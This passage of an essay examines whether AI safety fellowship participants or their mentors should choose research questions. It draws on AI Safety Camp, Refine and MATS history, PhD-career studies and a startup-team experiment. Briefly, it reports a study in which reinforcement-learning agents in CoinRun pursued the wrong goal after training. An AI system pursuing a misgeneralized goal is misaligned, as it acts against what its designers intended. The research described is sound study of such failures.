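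The second camp, held in the Czech countryside that October, also let fellows propose topics. The 21 who gave feedback rated the research sprint 4.5 out of 5 on average and the food 4.6, but the process of generating topics only 3.2. One wanted each team to write down a research question before anybody joined it, because proposals often described an interesting area without saying what the team would try to find out. Another had ended up on a team of people whose preferences hadn't fitted anywhere else and who had no topic in common. A third asked for an algorithm to ensure that no two people would want to swap teams, which is similar to the stable matching described earlier.

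### When the mentor came second

In the camps that followed, fellows still chose their own topics, and the organisers mostly gave teams a list of willing mentors to contact once they had chosen. The organisers managed to connect at most a few teams per camp with a suitable mentor. AI Safety Camp's summary of the fifth edition, from 2021, lists a research mentor for only two of the six teams.

One of the other four produced what is probably the camp's best-known result. Three fellows and an outside collaborator studied AI agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared at the machine-learning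 conference ICML in 2022.

Another team without a named mentor tried to divide neural networks into modules that people could interpret individually, but ran out of time before combining the pieces. A mentor might have warned that the project was too big. The same mentor might also have told the CoinRun team that moving a coin was not ambitious enough.

In early 2022, the independent alignment researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed a sample of fellows and mentors from these earlier camps. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Steiner reports being surprised by how little people had gained from mentorship. Most mentors understandably put in few hours, so the teams made the decisions, and the mentor gave occasional advice and usefully proofread the final report.

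Steiner's interviews suggest that a mentor who has little time and joins after the team has chosen its question doesn't add much. These teams had also done much of the scoping before they had a mentor, so the interviews don't show what the same mentor would have added by helping to choose or scope the question.

The fellows in Steiner's sample had chosen projects that excited them. They knew the camp was short and wanted to make something they could be proud of, but weren't trying to be as ambitious as possible. Steiner concluded that about 35% of what the camp did was to let people test whether research suited them, 30% was to give them evidence of their ability that they could show others, and only 15% was the research itself. Remmelt Ellen, the camp's coordinator, thought these weights were about right for the first five camps.

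If they were, a bad question did less harm at the camp than it would in a program that exists to produce papers. People can find out whether they enjoy research while working on a question that leads nowhere. Choosing the question themselves may also have made a good project stronger evidence of a participant's ability. Steiner suggests that more supervision would make a good project a weaker signal of ability, particularly in conceptual work, where much of the achievement is having the idea.

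### The switch to mentors' problems

The organisers reversed the order for the sixth edition, which ran online from January 2022. In November 2021, Adam Shimi posted *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open*, which invited people to collaborate on open problems that mentors would propose and supervise. One of the mentors was John Wentworth, who also supervised the MATS team that went through three ideas in three weeks. Some problems required no particular skills, while others required unusual ones such as evolutionary genetics or history.

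Steiner suspected that the organisers made the change because some teams had picked poor projects and run into trouble, and wondered whether better topics would make up for any loss of engagement. Ellen, replying in the comments, gave a different reason, saying the new format would serve mentors better. The two explanations are compatible, and the first camp's trouble with slow replies makes Ellen's easy to believe. It is much easier to ask a busy researcher to supervise a problem they already care about than one that five strangers have yet to choose.

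Ellen reported that the teams had made mixed progress so far. She said about three mentors were a little negative about having mentored a team, and three others were somewhat to very positive. She also thought about two fellows would probably keep working with their mentors individually. These are mentors' opinions of the experience, gathered while the camp was still going on, so they are weak evidence of whether the questions were better.

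By then, at least half of the teams had moved to angles their mentors hadn't planned for. Mentors had supplied the starting point, but the fellows decided to change it, perhaps because the mentors weren't there often enough to object. Comparing the fifth and sixth camps would therefore mean comparing teams that chose a question in week one with teams that, in many cases, chose one a bit later.

Ellen guessed that mentors' involvement was somewhat more likely to increase total research output than to reduce it, but that it made important new paradigms less likely. Steiner was less sure that it would increase output, because a mentor and a team might achieve as much working on separate topics as they would together, and mentors' ideas can also take an unpredictable amount of time.

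Some fellows got ideas of their own from working on the mentors' problems. One, a 61-year-old novelist, joined to work on somebody else's idea for a tabletop role-playing game about alignment, then developed a separate research idea with another fellow. Steiner had heard similar stories from people at earlier camps, who left excited about something only loosely related to their project.

The table shows how much else changed along with the source of the questions.

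| Edition | Format | Who supplied the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | Six weeks of preparation online, then ten days in person | Fellows |
| 2 to 5 (2018–2021) | In person at first, online from the fourth | Fellows, who then looked for a mentor |
| 6 (2022) | About five months online | Mentors |
| 7 (2022) | Planned as about two months in person | Experienced past fellows and reviewers, who invited others |
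| 8 to 11 (2023–2026) | Three to three and a half months online | Project leads, after vetting by the organisers |

The fellows also changed. Ellen describes those at the first camp as already quite knowledgeable, connected or experienced in AI safety, whereas later fellows had spent less time considering which problems to work on. The first camp may therefore have managed without mentors partly because its fellows needed them less. It also had at least five organisers for 21 fellows. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, two staff ran the ninth camp for 159.

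### Some fellows propose and the rest join

Since 2023, the camp has combined the two approaches by letting some people propose questions and recruiting others to work on them. The proposers, first called research leads and now project leads, don't have to be established researchers. AI Safety Camp's call for the 2026 edition accepted anyone at least a year into a PhD, and anyone who had completed a safety research program or an internship at a safety organisation. Other research experience could count too. (Projects aimed at stopping harmful AI development had different requirements.)

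A lead's proposal goes through several rounds before anybody joins:

1. The lead submits an idea, which may be somebody else's as long as the lead understands it and cites the source.
2. An organiser with similar interests comments on the written plan. Everyone who applies on time gets at least one call.
3. Previous leads and a few other trusted people may add comments.
4. The lead revises the plan, and the organisers judge only the revised version. For 2026, leads had three weeks between the two deadlines.
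5. The organisers publish the accepted plans, fellows apply to particular projects, and the leads choose their teams.

In its 2024 call, AI Safety Camp set out four things its organisers look for in a plan. The plan must explain convincingly how the project would make the world safer, and a remote team must be able to carry it out in three months. The organisers also consider what could go wrong, and reject a project if they think it would advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. Finally, they must believe that the lead has the skill, time and commitment not to let a team down.

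After that, the lead runs the project and decides how to change it if the original plan fails. The organisers can veto a project at the beginning but largely give up that power once work starts. This is almost the opposite of a MATS extension, where the most important judgement of a project comes several months in.

Most fellows at the camp still apply to work on other people's questions from a list, as they do at SPAR. The tenth edition attracted 405 applications for 32 projects, by AI Safety Camp's count. The camp differs from SPAR in who can add a project to the list. It would let Ana propose deleting reasoning steps after finishing one fellowship, even if she had spent those three months building Lund's benchmark. Since 2025, though, it has required leads to work on their own projects for at least ten hours a week, so Ana would have to do a good share of the work herself.

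Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, points out in a comment on an outside assessment of the camp that it has a much lower bar for its leads than MATS has for its mentors, so it can have many more leads and run a much bigger program. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* similarly understood the camp to be aiming for a structure that works without established mentors, who are in short supply. Linsefors acknowledges that some leads are learning on the job along with everyone else, which could cause problems, but she thinks the camp's structure deals with them.

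A team risks getting the drawbacks of both arrangements. Its members haven't chosen the question, and the person who did may have only a year's more experience than they do. The written comments and the call are supposed to catch the worst ideas and probably catch some, but a few rounds of comments can't replace the years that a good mentor has spent on an agenda. AI Safety Camp's organisers evidently see room for improvement, since they planned to evaluate the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously when people apply for the twelfth edition.

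Leads get unusually good practice at justifying a question, which seems to be the part of research that fellows find hardest. They have to persuade the organisers that the question matters, revise it in response to criticism, and then find out whether strangers want to spend three months on it. One person from MATS wrote that several MATS alumni credit the camp or SPAR with helping them learn to lead research, and argued that a shortage of people who can scope and lead projects is holding the field back.

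A team member's experience depends heavily on the lead. AI Safety Camp reports that in its tenth edition, Abram Demski gave near-weekly talks on Demski's own agenda and met individually with each of four fellows most weeks. Two of them became co-authors on a paper. A project on interpreting AI models that predict numerical data listed 23 people and reported intermediate results. In half of another team, fellows mainly ran individual projects and met weekly to discuss them, so some people who had joined a lead's project ended up with something close to their own question.

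### An assessment that mixes the formats

The camp's organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, tracked 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published something afterwards that didn't come out of their camp project. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they found eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

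From this they estimated that 5–10% of fellows become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't, and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. Their middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000. They didn't judge the quality of anyone's research. Arb's directors had attended the camp, though Holton investigated independently.

These figures suggest that a cheap, part-time program can change some careers, but they can't show whether fellows should choose their own questions. Fellows chose the topics in the fourth and fifth camps, and mentors chose them in the sixth. Holton trusted the data from these three camps more because they were all online and had a more consistent format. That is reasonable for estimating effects on careers, but the average combines the two arrangements we would want to compare. One commenter objected more generally that the camps had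 differed too much to evaluate together.

Separating the results by camp wouldn't help much. Suppose the sixth camp accounted for a third of the 101 people. If it had turned fellows into researchers at twice the rate of the other two camps, about four of the eight researchers would have come from it. If the rates had been equal, about three would have, so the case for mentors' questions would rest on a difference of about one person.

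The publication record is also inconclusive. The assessment repeats the organisers' list of six important alumni papers, which they compiled for a fundraising appeal. Five came from the first five camps, when fellows chose their questions, and one came from the sixth, when mentors chose them, so both arrangements averaged one paper per camp.

### Refine and the radical agenda

Adam Shimi, who had posted the call for the sixth camp, started Refine at the AI company Conjecture in 2022. The program paid five people to spend three months in London on conceptual alignment research, which uses argument and theory to try to work out what it would take for AI systems to do what people want. Shimi wanted more variety in this research, and set out to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas" instead of people who followed established approaches.

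Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* explains why such people might need a program. Someone who starts alone has trouble getting feedback, because the main way to get it is to ask other researchers and a newcomer usually doesn't know any. Refine therefore offered fellows company and criticism, but no mentor whose agenda they could join. They had more freedom than participants in the first AI Safety Camp, who at least had to find a few other people interested in the same topic.

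Refine failed completely by Shimi's own standard, scoring zero out of five. *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022) reports that two of the five fellows were pursuing their own ideas, but these did not differ radically from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

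Despite the low score, all five fellows said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Several established researchers told Shimi that the fellows understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. Others were critical, and some of the fellows had worked on alignment before they arrived.

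Shimi blames the result on how the program was run. It had advertised on websites and chat groats where people already interested in AI safety gather, so it attracted people who were alike in many ways and would not have reached linguists or sociologists. The program could also have selected fellows more strictly. Shimi thinks an independent researcher has to want to start on conceptual work immediately, cope with the emotional and financial strain, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most fellows did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one.

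Shimi's last explanation matters most for programs that want fellows to choose their own questions. Refine consisted mostly of discussing a couple of Shimi's own frameworks and giving feedback on fellows' ideas. Shimi came to think it should have started with a broad tour of existing research, explicit exercises, and an early effort to find as many holes as possible in fellows' understanding of the problem. Feedback would then have been far more effective, because whoever gave it would have spent less time translating each idea into something relevant to alignment. So even a program devoted to original ideas may need to spend its first weeks teaching fellows about existing research.

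Shimi also began to doubt the program's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard part, working out what would solve the problem, to the next generation. Shimi had a plan for working on that part directly at Conjecture, and thought other people were better at running programs. MATS and similar programs had also grown since Refine began. Only some of Shimi's reasons for not running Refine again concerned the five fellows' results.

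More than a year later, someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi argued that it had been more successful than Shimi allowed. This person said that even a program that did everything right would rarely produce a genuinely new direction, and would usually succeed by producing a variation on an existing approach. They thought at least two of the five fellows had succeeded by that standard. Another participant in the discussion preferred to judge success by whether established researchers thought the fellows were well on their way to promising directions of their own.

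The first defender has a good statistical point. Even if an excellent program could expect one fellow in ten to develop a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. At one in five, that would happen about a third of the time. Shimi's result is good evidence against the idea that most talented people will invent a new agenda if left alone for three months, but few people believed that.

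The same defender agreed that three months was clearly too short. But a longer program would have to be very good, because otherwise its fellows might achieve more on their own. Refine's manager was also inexperienced, and Shimi describes running the program as a crash course in management. A longer program with an experienced director and a few sociologists might have done better, or it might have shown that the target was unrealistic.

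MATS seems to have moved away from open-ended research at around the same time. In a comment on Shimi's retrospective, a participant in the first MATS pilot, in 2021–22, recalled that it had been more open-ended than later cohorts, which became more like apprenticeships. The participant had found the openness helpful but was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another commenter asked for figures on how many conceptual researchers MATS and similar programs had produced. Shimi didn't know of any, so the result of zero out of five couldn't be compared with other programs' results.

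## What do studies of PhD students and startup teams show about choosing one's own topic?

The 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programs, mentioned at the start, found no published comparison group. None of the programs had followed up the applicants it turned down, matched its fellows with similar people elsewhere, or assigned anyone at random. They could do some of this with little extra work. They all score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so a program could compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

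Randomising admissions would show whether a fellowship helps, but not who should choose the question, because admitted and rejected applicants would differ in far more than who chose their question. To test that, a program would have to admit fellows as usual and then let a random half propose their own questions. Nobody would lose a place, so the usual objection to randomising admissions would not apply, but no program has reported trying this.

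The closest evidence comes from studies of PhD students, whose careers researchers can follow for decades, and of undergraduates who invented startups for a compulsory course. Some of these studies measure who chose the topic, while others measure topic divergence, which is how far a junior researcher's topics depart from their supervisor's. A finding about divergence doesn't settle who should choose, because a supervisor can assign a question far from their own work and a student can choose one close to it.

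### Who pays for a student's autonomy

*Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) studied 162 professors and their 791 PhD students in life science labs at Japanese universities. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term.

This creates a conflict of interest. The supervisor loses out in the short term, presumably because a student who is still learning to set up a project produces less for the lab. The benefit comes later and goes mostly to the student. Supervisors therefore have a reason to direct students closely, even if both know that more autonomy would be better for the student. Supervisors can make up for some of this loss over time, through the students' labour or the reputation they gain from former students. But Shibayama found that this typically happens when students have had little room to explore, which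 makes their work less original.

Fellowship mentors probably face the same conflict more strongly. A Japanese PhD program usually lasts three years after a master's degree, and a 12-week fellowship is about 8% as long. If a fellow spends the first four weeks learning to scope a question, the mentor has only eight weeks left to benefit from the fellow's work. Some mentors have a reason to be patient, such as wanting to hire the fellow afterwards. MATS has also used past fellows' ratings when deciding how many fellows returning mentors can take, which gives mentors some reason to care what fellows get out of the program.

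Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, used a survey and publication records to study the later careers of Japanese life scientists. They asked 188 scientists who had become supervisors how much responsibility they had taken during their PhDs for five parts of research: setting the subject, forming a hypothesis, planning the experiment, performing it and writing the paper. Forty-six percent remembered having major responsibility for setting the subject.

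Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama grouped setting the subject, forming the hypothesis and writing as "upstream" work. Scientists who had taken major responsibility for this work during their PhD were 37% more likely to have reached associate professor than those who had taken none, and 8.2% more likely to have reached full professor. Responsibility for setting the subject also predicted promotion when tested separately. Neither planning and performing experiments nor taking upstream responsibility in the first research job after the PhD predicted promotion.

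Scientists who had worked on unconventional topics during their PhDs were 67% more likely to have published something original in the previous five years. A topic counted as unconventional if it was up to date, crossed disciplines or used an unorthodox method. Upstream responsibility didn't predict originality, and unconventional topics didn't predict promotion.

So responsibility for choosing the topic seems to have mattered for rank, while originality seems to have depended on the topic itself. A fellow with complete freedom might still propose something conventional, such as running the hint test on ten more models. A mentor who assigned a more unusual question might do more for that fellow's originality, though perhaps less for their ability to run a research group.

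These figures are easy to overinterpret. Respondents who finished their PhDs in the 1990s were recalling who chose a topic more than 20 years earlier, and a successful professor may remember having a larger role in the choice than the supervisor would. Supervisors may also have given more responsibility to the students who already looked most promising. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama partly addressed this by controlling for papers that students published before starting the PhD, but a supervisor who works with a student every day can see signs of promise that aren't in a publication list.

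They also found that supervisors tend to repeat their own training. Those who had taken major responsibility for setting their PhD subject were 27% more likely to give their own students that responsibility. The same could happen in fellowships, since MATS fellows can go on to mentor at SPAR. Fellows who are never asked to propose a research question may not ask their own mentees to propose one.

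### Does it pay to leave the mentor's topics?

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They mainly wanted to know what an exceptional mentor adds, so they grouped mentors with similar records on 11 measures, including citations, field and number of students. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize and the others didn't. They estimated that students of the future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes as students of the other mentors.

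Their model also included how much a student's topics differed from their mentor's. Students whose topics differed more were more likely to win a prize and to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. An increase of 0.1 in the measure of dissimilarity was associated with about 20% higher odds of a prize and 35% higher odds of election to the academy. Students who wrote a large share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to achieve either.

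Ma and colleagues suggest that good mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which students learn by working alongside them. This can include how to select a problem and frame a question, and students can apply it to a new topic. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that mentees have a responsibility to branch out and break new ground. If this is right, a fellow can learn something about choosing questions by watching a mentor work on the mentor's own question, provided the fellow later applies it to a different one.

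The careful matching made the mentors comparable, but the students who left their mentor's topics may still have been more confident or more talented than those who stayed. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the data cover whole careers. Some scientists may have moved away from their mentor's topics after they became successful, when a prize, a permanent job and a large grant made it easier to try something new.

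For about ten years after graduation, students of the mentors who never won a prize averaged more citations than students of the mentors who did, at 37 a year against 28. After that, the prizewinners' students did better. Anyone who compared the two groups after five years would have preferred the mentors whose students did worse in the long run, and fellowships rarely wait even five years to judge their results.

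*Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues, examined 11,289 biomedical scientists who had trained with 5,632 advisors at US research universities and then started their own labs. Over their first ten years of running a lab, those whose research overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win R01 grants, the main grants that the US National Institutes of Health gives to independent researchers. They also won more of these grants, published more papers and received more citations. This is nearly the opposite of what a fellow might conclude from the previous study alone, which is that they should leave their mentor's agenda as soon as possible.

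Ding and colleagues considered whether overlap might help students by giving them more of the advisor's tacit knowledge or letting them benefit from the advisor's status. They also considered whether it might hurt students by making them look dependent or putting them in competition with the advisor. To separate the two possible benefits, Ding and colleagues compared advisors of different status and found that overlap helped less when the advisor had higher status. This is the opposite of what one would expect if students benefited mainly from the advisor's status.

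Both teams use tacit knowledge to explain their results, although the results point in opposite directions. Both could be right if students learn more by staying close to their mentor's work, then get more out of what they learned by moving away from it. This would fit the timing of the measurements, since Ding and colleagues measured the first ten years and Ma and colleagues measured prizes and honours that often come much later. It would also fit Shibayama's finding about short-term and long-term performance. But nobody has followed the same people through both stages to check, and grant reviewers may simply prefer applicants who continue work that has already succeeded.

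Ding and colleagues found no relationship between overlap and how disruptive a scientist's early papers were, meaning roughly how far those papers displaced earlier work instead of building on it.

### How far is moderately far?

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, suggest another way to reconcile the two. They analysed more than 500,000 mentor–student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and found that students who ended up a moderate distance from their mentor's topics had more citations than those who stayed very close or went very far.

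If outcomes improve with distance up to a point and then worsen, a study will find that distance helps or hurts depending on which side of that point its subjects fall. More independence could therefore be better for one group and worse for another. This might explain the different findings of the two earlier studies, but nobody has shown that their scientists were on different sides.

To measure distance, Xing and colleagues draw a network for each mentor and student. Every paper by either of them is a point, and a line joins two papers if some later paper cites both. The distance between two papers is the smallest number of lines on a path from one to the other. Topic divergence, L, is the average distance over every combination of one student paper and one mentor paper:

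L = (1 / (|E| × |R|)) × Σ d(e, r)

E is the set of the student's papers and R is the set of the mentor's. |E| and |R| are the sizes of these sets, and d(e, r) is the distance between a student's paper e and a mentor's paper r.

Suppose Ana and Lund from the earlier example have each written two papers, and the four papers form a chain: Ana's second, Ana's first, Lund's first, Lund's second. Ana's first paper is one step from Lund's first and two from Lund's second. Ana's second paper is two steps from Lund's first and three from Lund's second. The average of 1, 2, 2 and 3 is 2, so L = 2.

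L can go down even when Ana's work becomes less like Lund's, because Xing and colleagues give two unconnected papers the longest distance that occurs elsewhere in the network. Suppose the line between Ana's two papers disappears, so that her second paper has no connection to anything. The longest path left is two steps, so the average falls to (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.75. Real networks contain many more papers and won't usually behave this way, though the measure may still understate the most radical departures.

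Xing and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use citations. They used a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning, then calculated how far apart the student's and mentor's papers were. The inverted U appeared again in all three fields, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the first measure.

Another of their results bears more directly than the hill on which question a fellow should pick. They divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, on which the mentor had published the most, and secondary ones. Students who reached the top 20% by citations and also overtook their mentor tended to begin in the mentor's secondary topics and then move on to new topics of their own. Students rarely did better than their mentor in a primary topic. In chemistry, about 3% of all students did, while nearly 40% did better than their mentor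 in the secondary topics.

Suppose Lund mostly builds benchmarks but has also published a little on how models reason. Ana's idea of deleting reasoning steps would then fall in one of Lund's secondary topics. Lund would know enough to see what was wrong with it, but probably wouldn't have answered all the obvious questions. Many fellowship mentors already ask for something close to this when they invite proposals near their own interests.

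Part of the pattern may come from how Xing and colleagues assigned credit. When comparing topics, they divided each paper's citations by its number of authors. If students write more papers with their mentor in the mentor's primary topics, they automatically get a smaller share of the credit in those topics. The model also accounted for only 16% to 20% of the variation in students' impact, even with productivity, career length and the mentor's own citations included.

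*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) points to a different kind of moderate distance. Researchers whose work combined the expertise of two distinct mentors, one from the PhD and one from the job after it, had better odds of staying in research. Many fellows arrive with expertise from another field. The hospital pharmacist who developed a question about drug doses with a monitoring researcher would combine two areas in much the same way.

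### The people missing from the data

These career studies mostly leave out people who tried research and gave up. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and limited their main career comparisons to people who first published before 1990. Everyone in Ding and colleagues' sample had a lab. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama started with 1,546 Japanese PhD graduates and could identify only 587, or 38%, who still had academic jobs in 2017.

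Leaving out students who left science could reverse a study's result. To take invented numbers, suppose 100 students stay close to their mentor's topics, and 60 of them remain in science and collect an average of 100 citations each. Another 100 go their own way, and 30 of them remain and collect an average of 150. In a study of only those who remained, independence would appear to raise citations by half. But if those who left have no citations, the average across everyone who started is 60 for the students who stayed close and 45 for the independent ones. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't count students who tried early independence and then left academia.

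These datasets would not include a fellow who picks a bad question, finishes with nothing to show and goes back to their old job. Fellowships should worry about such fellows, who matter at least as much as the people the datasets do include.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of safety research. A short report that persuaded one AI company to stop relying on its models' written reasoning might prevent a serious accident but collect only 12 citations. Policy fellows may write for a handful of officials who never cite anything. The follow-up to Shibayama's study avoids part of this problem by using job rank, but job rank doesn't measure whether someone's research improved safety either.

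Distance is also harder to define for fellows. A physicist who joins a safety fellowship has already left their PhD supervisor's topics, whatever they work on next. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research finding that papers that depart sharply from an author's previous work tend to attract fewer citations. Such a fellow might benefit from staying close to the new mentor's topics for a while, because the move into AI safety is already a large change.

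We would learn rather little about the first 12 weeks even from a perfectly measured effect of topic divergence. If a fellow goes on to write 20 papers, the minimum for the scientists in Xing and colleagues' sample, the fellowship project supplies only 5% of the paper-to-paper distances in their average. Someone could start with a mentor's question and still have a very independent career. Early topics can lead people into later ones, but only 14% of Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama's respondents continued their PhD projects in their next research job. That study and Shibayama's are more relevant to fellowships because both covered responsibility during training, not only later careers.

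### An experiment with 310 startup teams

*Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with random assignment, which the career studies lack. It ran over three semesters with 939 students, mostly future engineers, in a compulsory business course at a German university. Students worked in teams, usually of three, to develop a business idea over 11 weeks. Neither the students nor their mentors knew they were part of an experiment.

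The researchers varied two choices separately, which gave four groups. Some students picked their own teammates, while others received them at random. Some teams came up with their own idea, while others received one of 15 ideas at random. Each of the 15 came as a page that described a problem and pointed towards a solution.

Each team produced a pitch deck of up to ten slides. Forty entrepreneurs and investors judged the decks without seeing the students' names, and three judges scored each deck. They rated its novelty, feasibility and market potential, and estimated its chance of success and how likely they would be to invite the team to a meeting. Each judge also divided an imaginary $1 million among the decks they had read.

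The table compares each group with the teams that chose neither. The overall score combines all six ratings and is measured in standard deviations. The second-to-last column gives the difference in the judges' estimates of the chance of success, in percentage points, and the last column gives the difference in the teams' own estimates.

| Team chose | Overall score, adjusted | Overall score, unadjusted | Judges' estimate of success | Team's own estimate |
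|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teammates only | +0.20 | +0.05 | +4.5 | −6.6 |
| Idea only | +0.40 | +0.27 | +9.4 | −1.2 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.10 | +2.1 | +13.8 |

Teams that chose only their idea did best. Judges gave them an average of $31,092 of the imaginary money, compared with $14,103 for teams that chose neither, and rated their ideas 3.78 out of 7 for novelty, compared with 3.00. The ideas weren't rated significantly more feasible. Teams that chose both got almost none of the benefit, and their overall score wasn't significantly different from that of teams that chose neither.

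The adjusted scores allow for differences between judges, mentors and semesters, which matters because the mentors weren't evenly spread across the groups. In the third semester, for example, five mentors taught both groups that chose their ideas, and another five taught both groups that didn't. The adjustment makes the advantage of choosing an idea about 50% larger, and the advantage of choosing teammates about four times as large. The group that chose only its ideas scored highest with or without the adjustment. The order of the two middle groups depends on the adjustment, so that order is unreliable.

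Boss and colleagues tested several explanations, the simplest being that the 15 assigned ideas were bad. They had people write short descriptions of those ideas and of 15 randomly selected ideas that students had chosen, then asked 20 online raters to score them. The scores did not differ significantly, but with only 20 raters, each reading one-paragraph descriptions of ten ideas, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

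Choosing may also help because teams pick ideas that suit them. Teams that chose their ideas reported a better match with their interests and skills, which accounted for only about 13% of the improvement in the overall score. Boss and colleagues attribute part of the rest to motivation, which they couldn't measure well.

Boss and colleagues had more trouble explaining why teams that chose both did so much worse than teams that chose only an idea. Students who picked their own teammates tended to pick people they knew or who resembled them, but the lack of diversity didn't explain the drop. The best clue is that teams that chose both thought their projects were far more likely to succeed (see the table's last column), and the judges mostly disagreed. Boss and colleagues suspect that these teams became overconfident early and stopped looking for problems. The evidence that they stopped looking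 is thin, since attendance, the study's one rough measure of effort, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

*Organizing for Entrepreneurship* (Boss, Ihl and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, also suggested that making so many choices was mentally tiring. It reported that choosing both their ideas and their teammates made students more satisfied without a matching improvement in their work. This should concern programs that judge themselves by fellows' feedback. For instance, all five Refine fellows would have highly recommended the program, although none had produced the radical agenda it was looking for.

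### From pitch decks to research projects

The course lasted about as long as a fellowship, but the students had one 90-minute tutorial a week, or 16.5 hours in total, plus any work they did at home. A full-time fellow works more than 16.5 hours in the first three days.

Boss and colleagues also assigned ideas at random, without asking whether anyone on the team cared about the problem. At SPAR, fellows and mentors choose each other, so some of the matching has already happened. Fellowship mentors also care and know a lot about the questions they propose, whereas the course's mentors were helping with ideas from somebody else's list. Assigning questions therefore probably does less harm in a fellowship than assigning ideas did in this course.

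The quality of the ideas is the bigger difference. An engineering student has used plenty of products and may be as good as anyone at noticing when one is annoying. The raters couldn't tell the students' ideas from the assigned ones. So the experiment suggests that choosing is worth roughly 0.4 standard deviations when the chosen idea is about as good as the alternative. A newcomer to AI safety may well propose a worse question than the mentor would. If it is only slightly worse, the extra motivation could make up for it. If it is one of the hopeless ideas that experienced researchers say newcomers often have, the fellow will mostly just spend more effort on it.

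The judges also saw only a pitch deck, which is more like the research plan that MATS fellows write partway through the program than like a finished paper. An idea can be novel, suit the team and win over an investor, then fail when somebody tries to build it. Choosing the idea raised novelty far more reliably than feasibility, and a 12-week research project has to be feasible.

The experiment is more useful for deciding how to form teams. The first AI Safety Camp gave fellows some choice over both their teammates and their question. A program that wanted to copy the experiment's best group would let each team choose its question but have staff choose the team's members, ideally before anyone had become attached to an idea. That would be awkward, because three strangers would have to agree on a question in the first week. The students managed this, but they were choosing a business idea for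 a course, not the project that would matter most on their next job application. Fellows who work alone, as GovAI's research fellows do, can't form a team of friends, so the problem with choosing both may not apply to them.

Boss and colleagues didn't test the arrangement that fellowships use most, which is choosing from a mentor's list. Nobody in the experiment could read all 15 ideas and pick one. Choosing from a list might give fellows much of the better match, and perhaps some of the motivation, while keeping the mentor's judgement about which questions are worth asking. But it might provide very little of either if people are motivated by having thought of the idea themselves. That is a real possibility, because the match explained only a small part of the benefit.

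A fellowship could test this by randomly assigning fellows either to choose a question from a list or to propose their own, then asking outside researchers to judge the results without knowing which was which. It would need about 100 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. MATS had 108 fellows accept places in summer 2026, so two cohorts of that size would be enough. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 400 fellows in each group, or more than seven such cohorts, so several programs would have to run the experiment together.

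## Do mentors' questions narrow the range of safety research?

A mentor's question can be good for the fellow who works on it but bad for the field if several hundred other fellows are working on similar ones. Adam Shimi had this worry when setting up Refine. In an argument published by Conjecture in 2022, Shimi said that no existing approach to alignment looked likely to solve the whole problem, so the field needed many more people attacking it from different angles. But almost every program for training conceptual researchers followed what Shimi called the "accelerated PhD" model, in which newcomers learned from mentors who already had an approach. Shimi argued that these newcomers also absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem was, and then found it hard to see it any other way.

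For instance, a fellow who spends 12 weeks on the hint test gets used to treating the honesty of models' written reasoning as part of safety, and may never ask whether anyone should rely on reading it.

Fellows copying their mentors' research areas wouldn't by itself narrow the field. Suppose programs recruit mentors in proportion to the number of researchers in each area, and every fellow stays in their mentor's area. An area with 30% of the researchers then gets about 30% of the fellows and keeps its share. Small areas are more vulnerable. If 2% of researchers work in an area and a program picks 40 mentors at random, there is a 45% chance that none of them comes from that area. An area with no senior researchers gets no fellows. Programs that recruit only through mentors can therefore keep large areas going indefinitely while new ones struggle to start, unless someone deliberately makes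 room for them.

### MATS's research mix

MATS is big enough for its choice of mentors to affect the whole field. In 2024, it compared its cohort of about 60 with an estimated 500 technical safety researchers and warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field.

In that cohort, from winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations a model performs. MATS thought this was too much and planned to support more work on evaluations (tests of what models can do) and on oversight and control, which aim to supervise AI systems and limit the damage they could cause.

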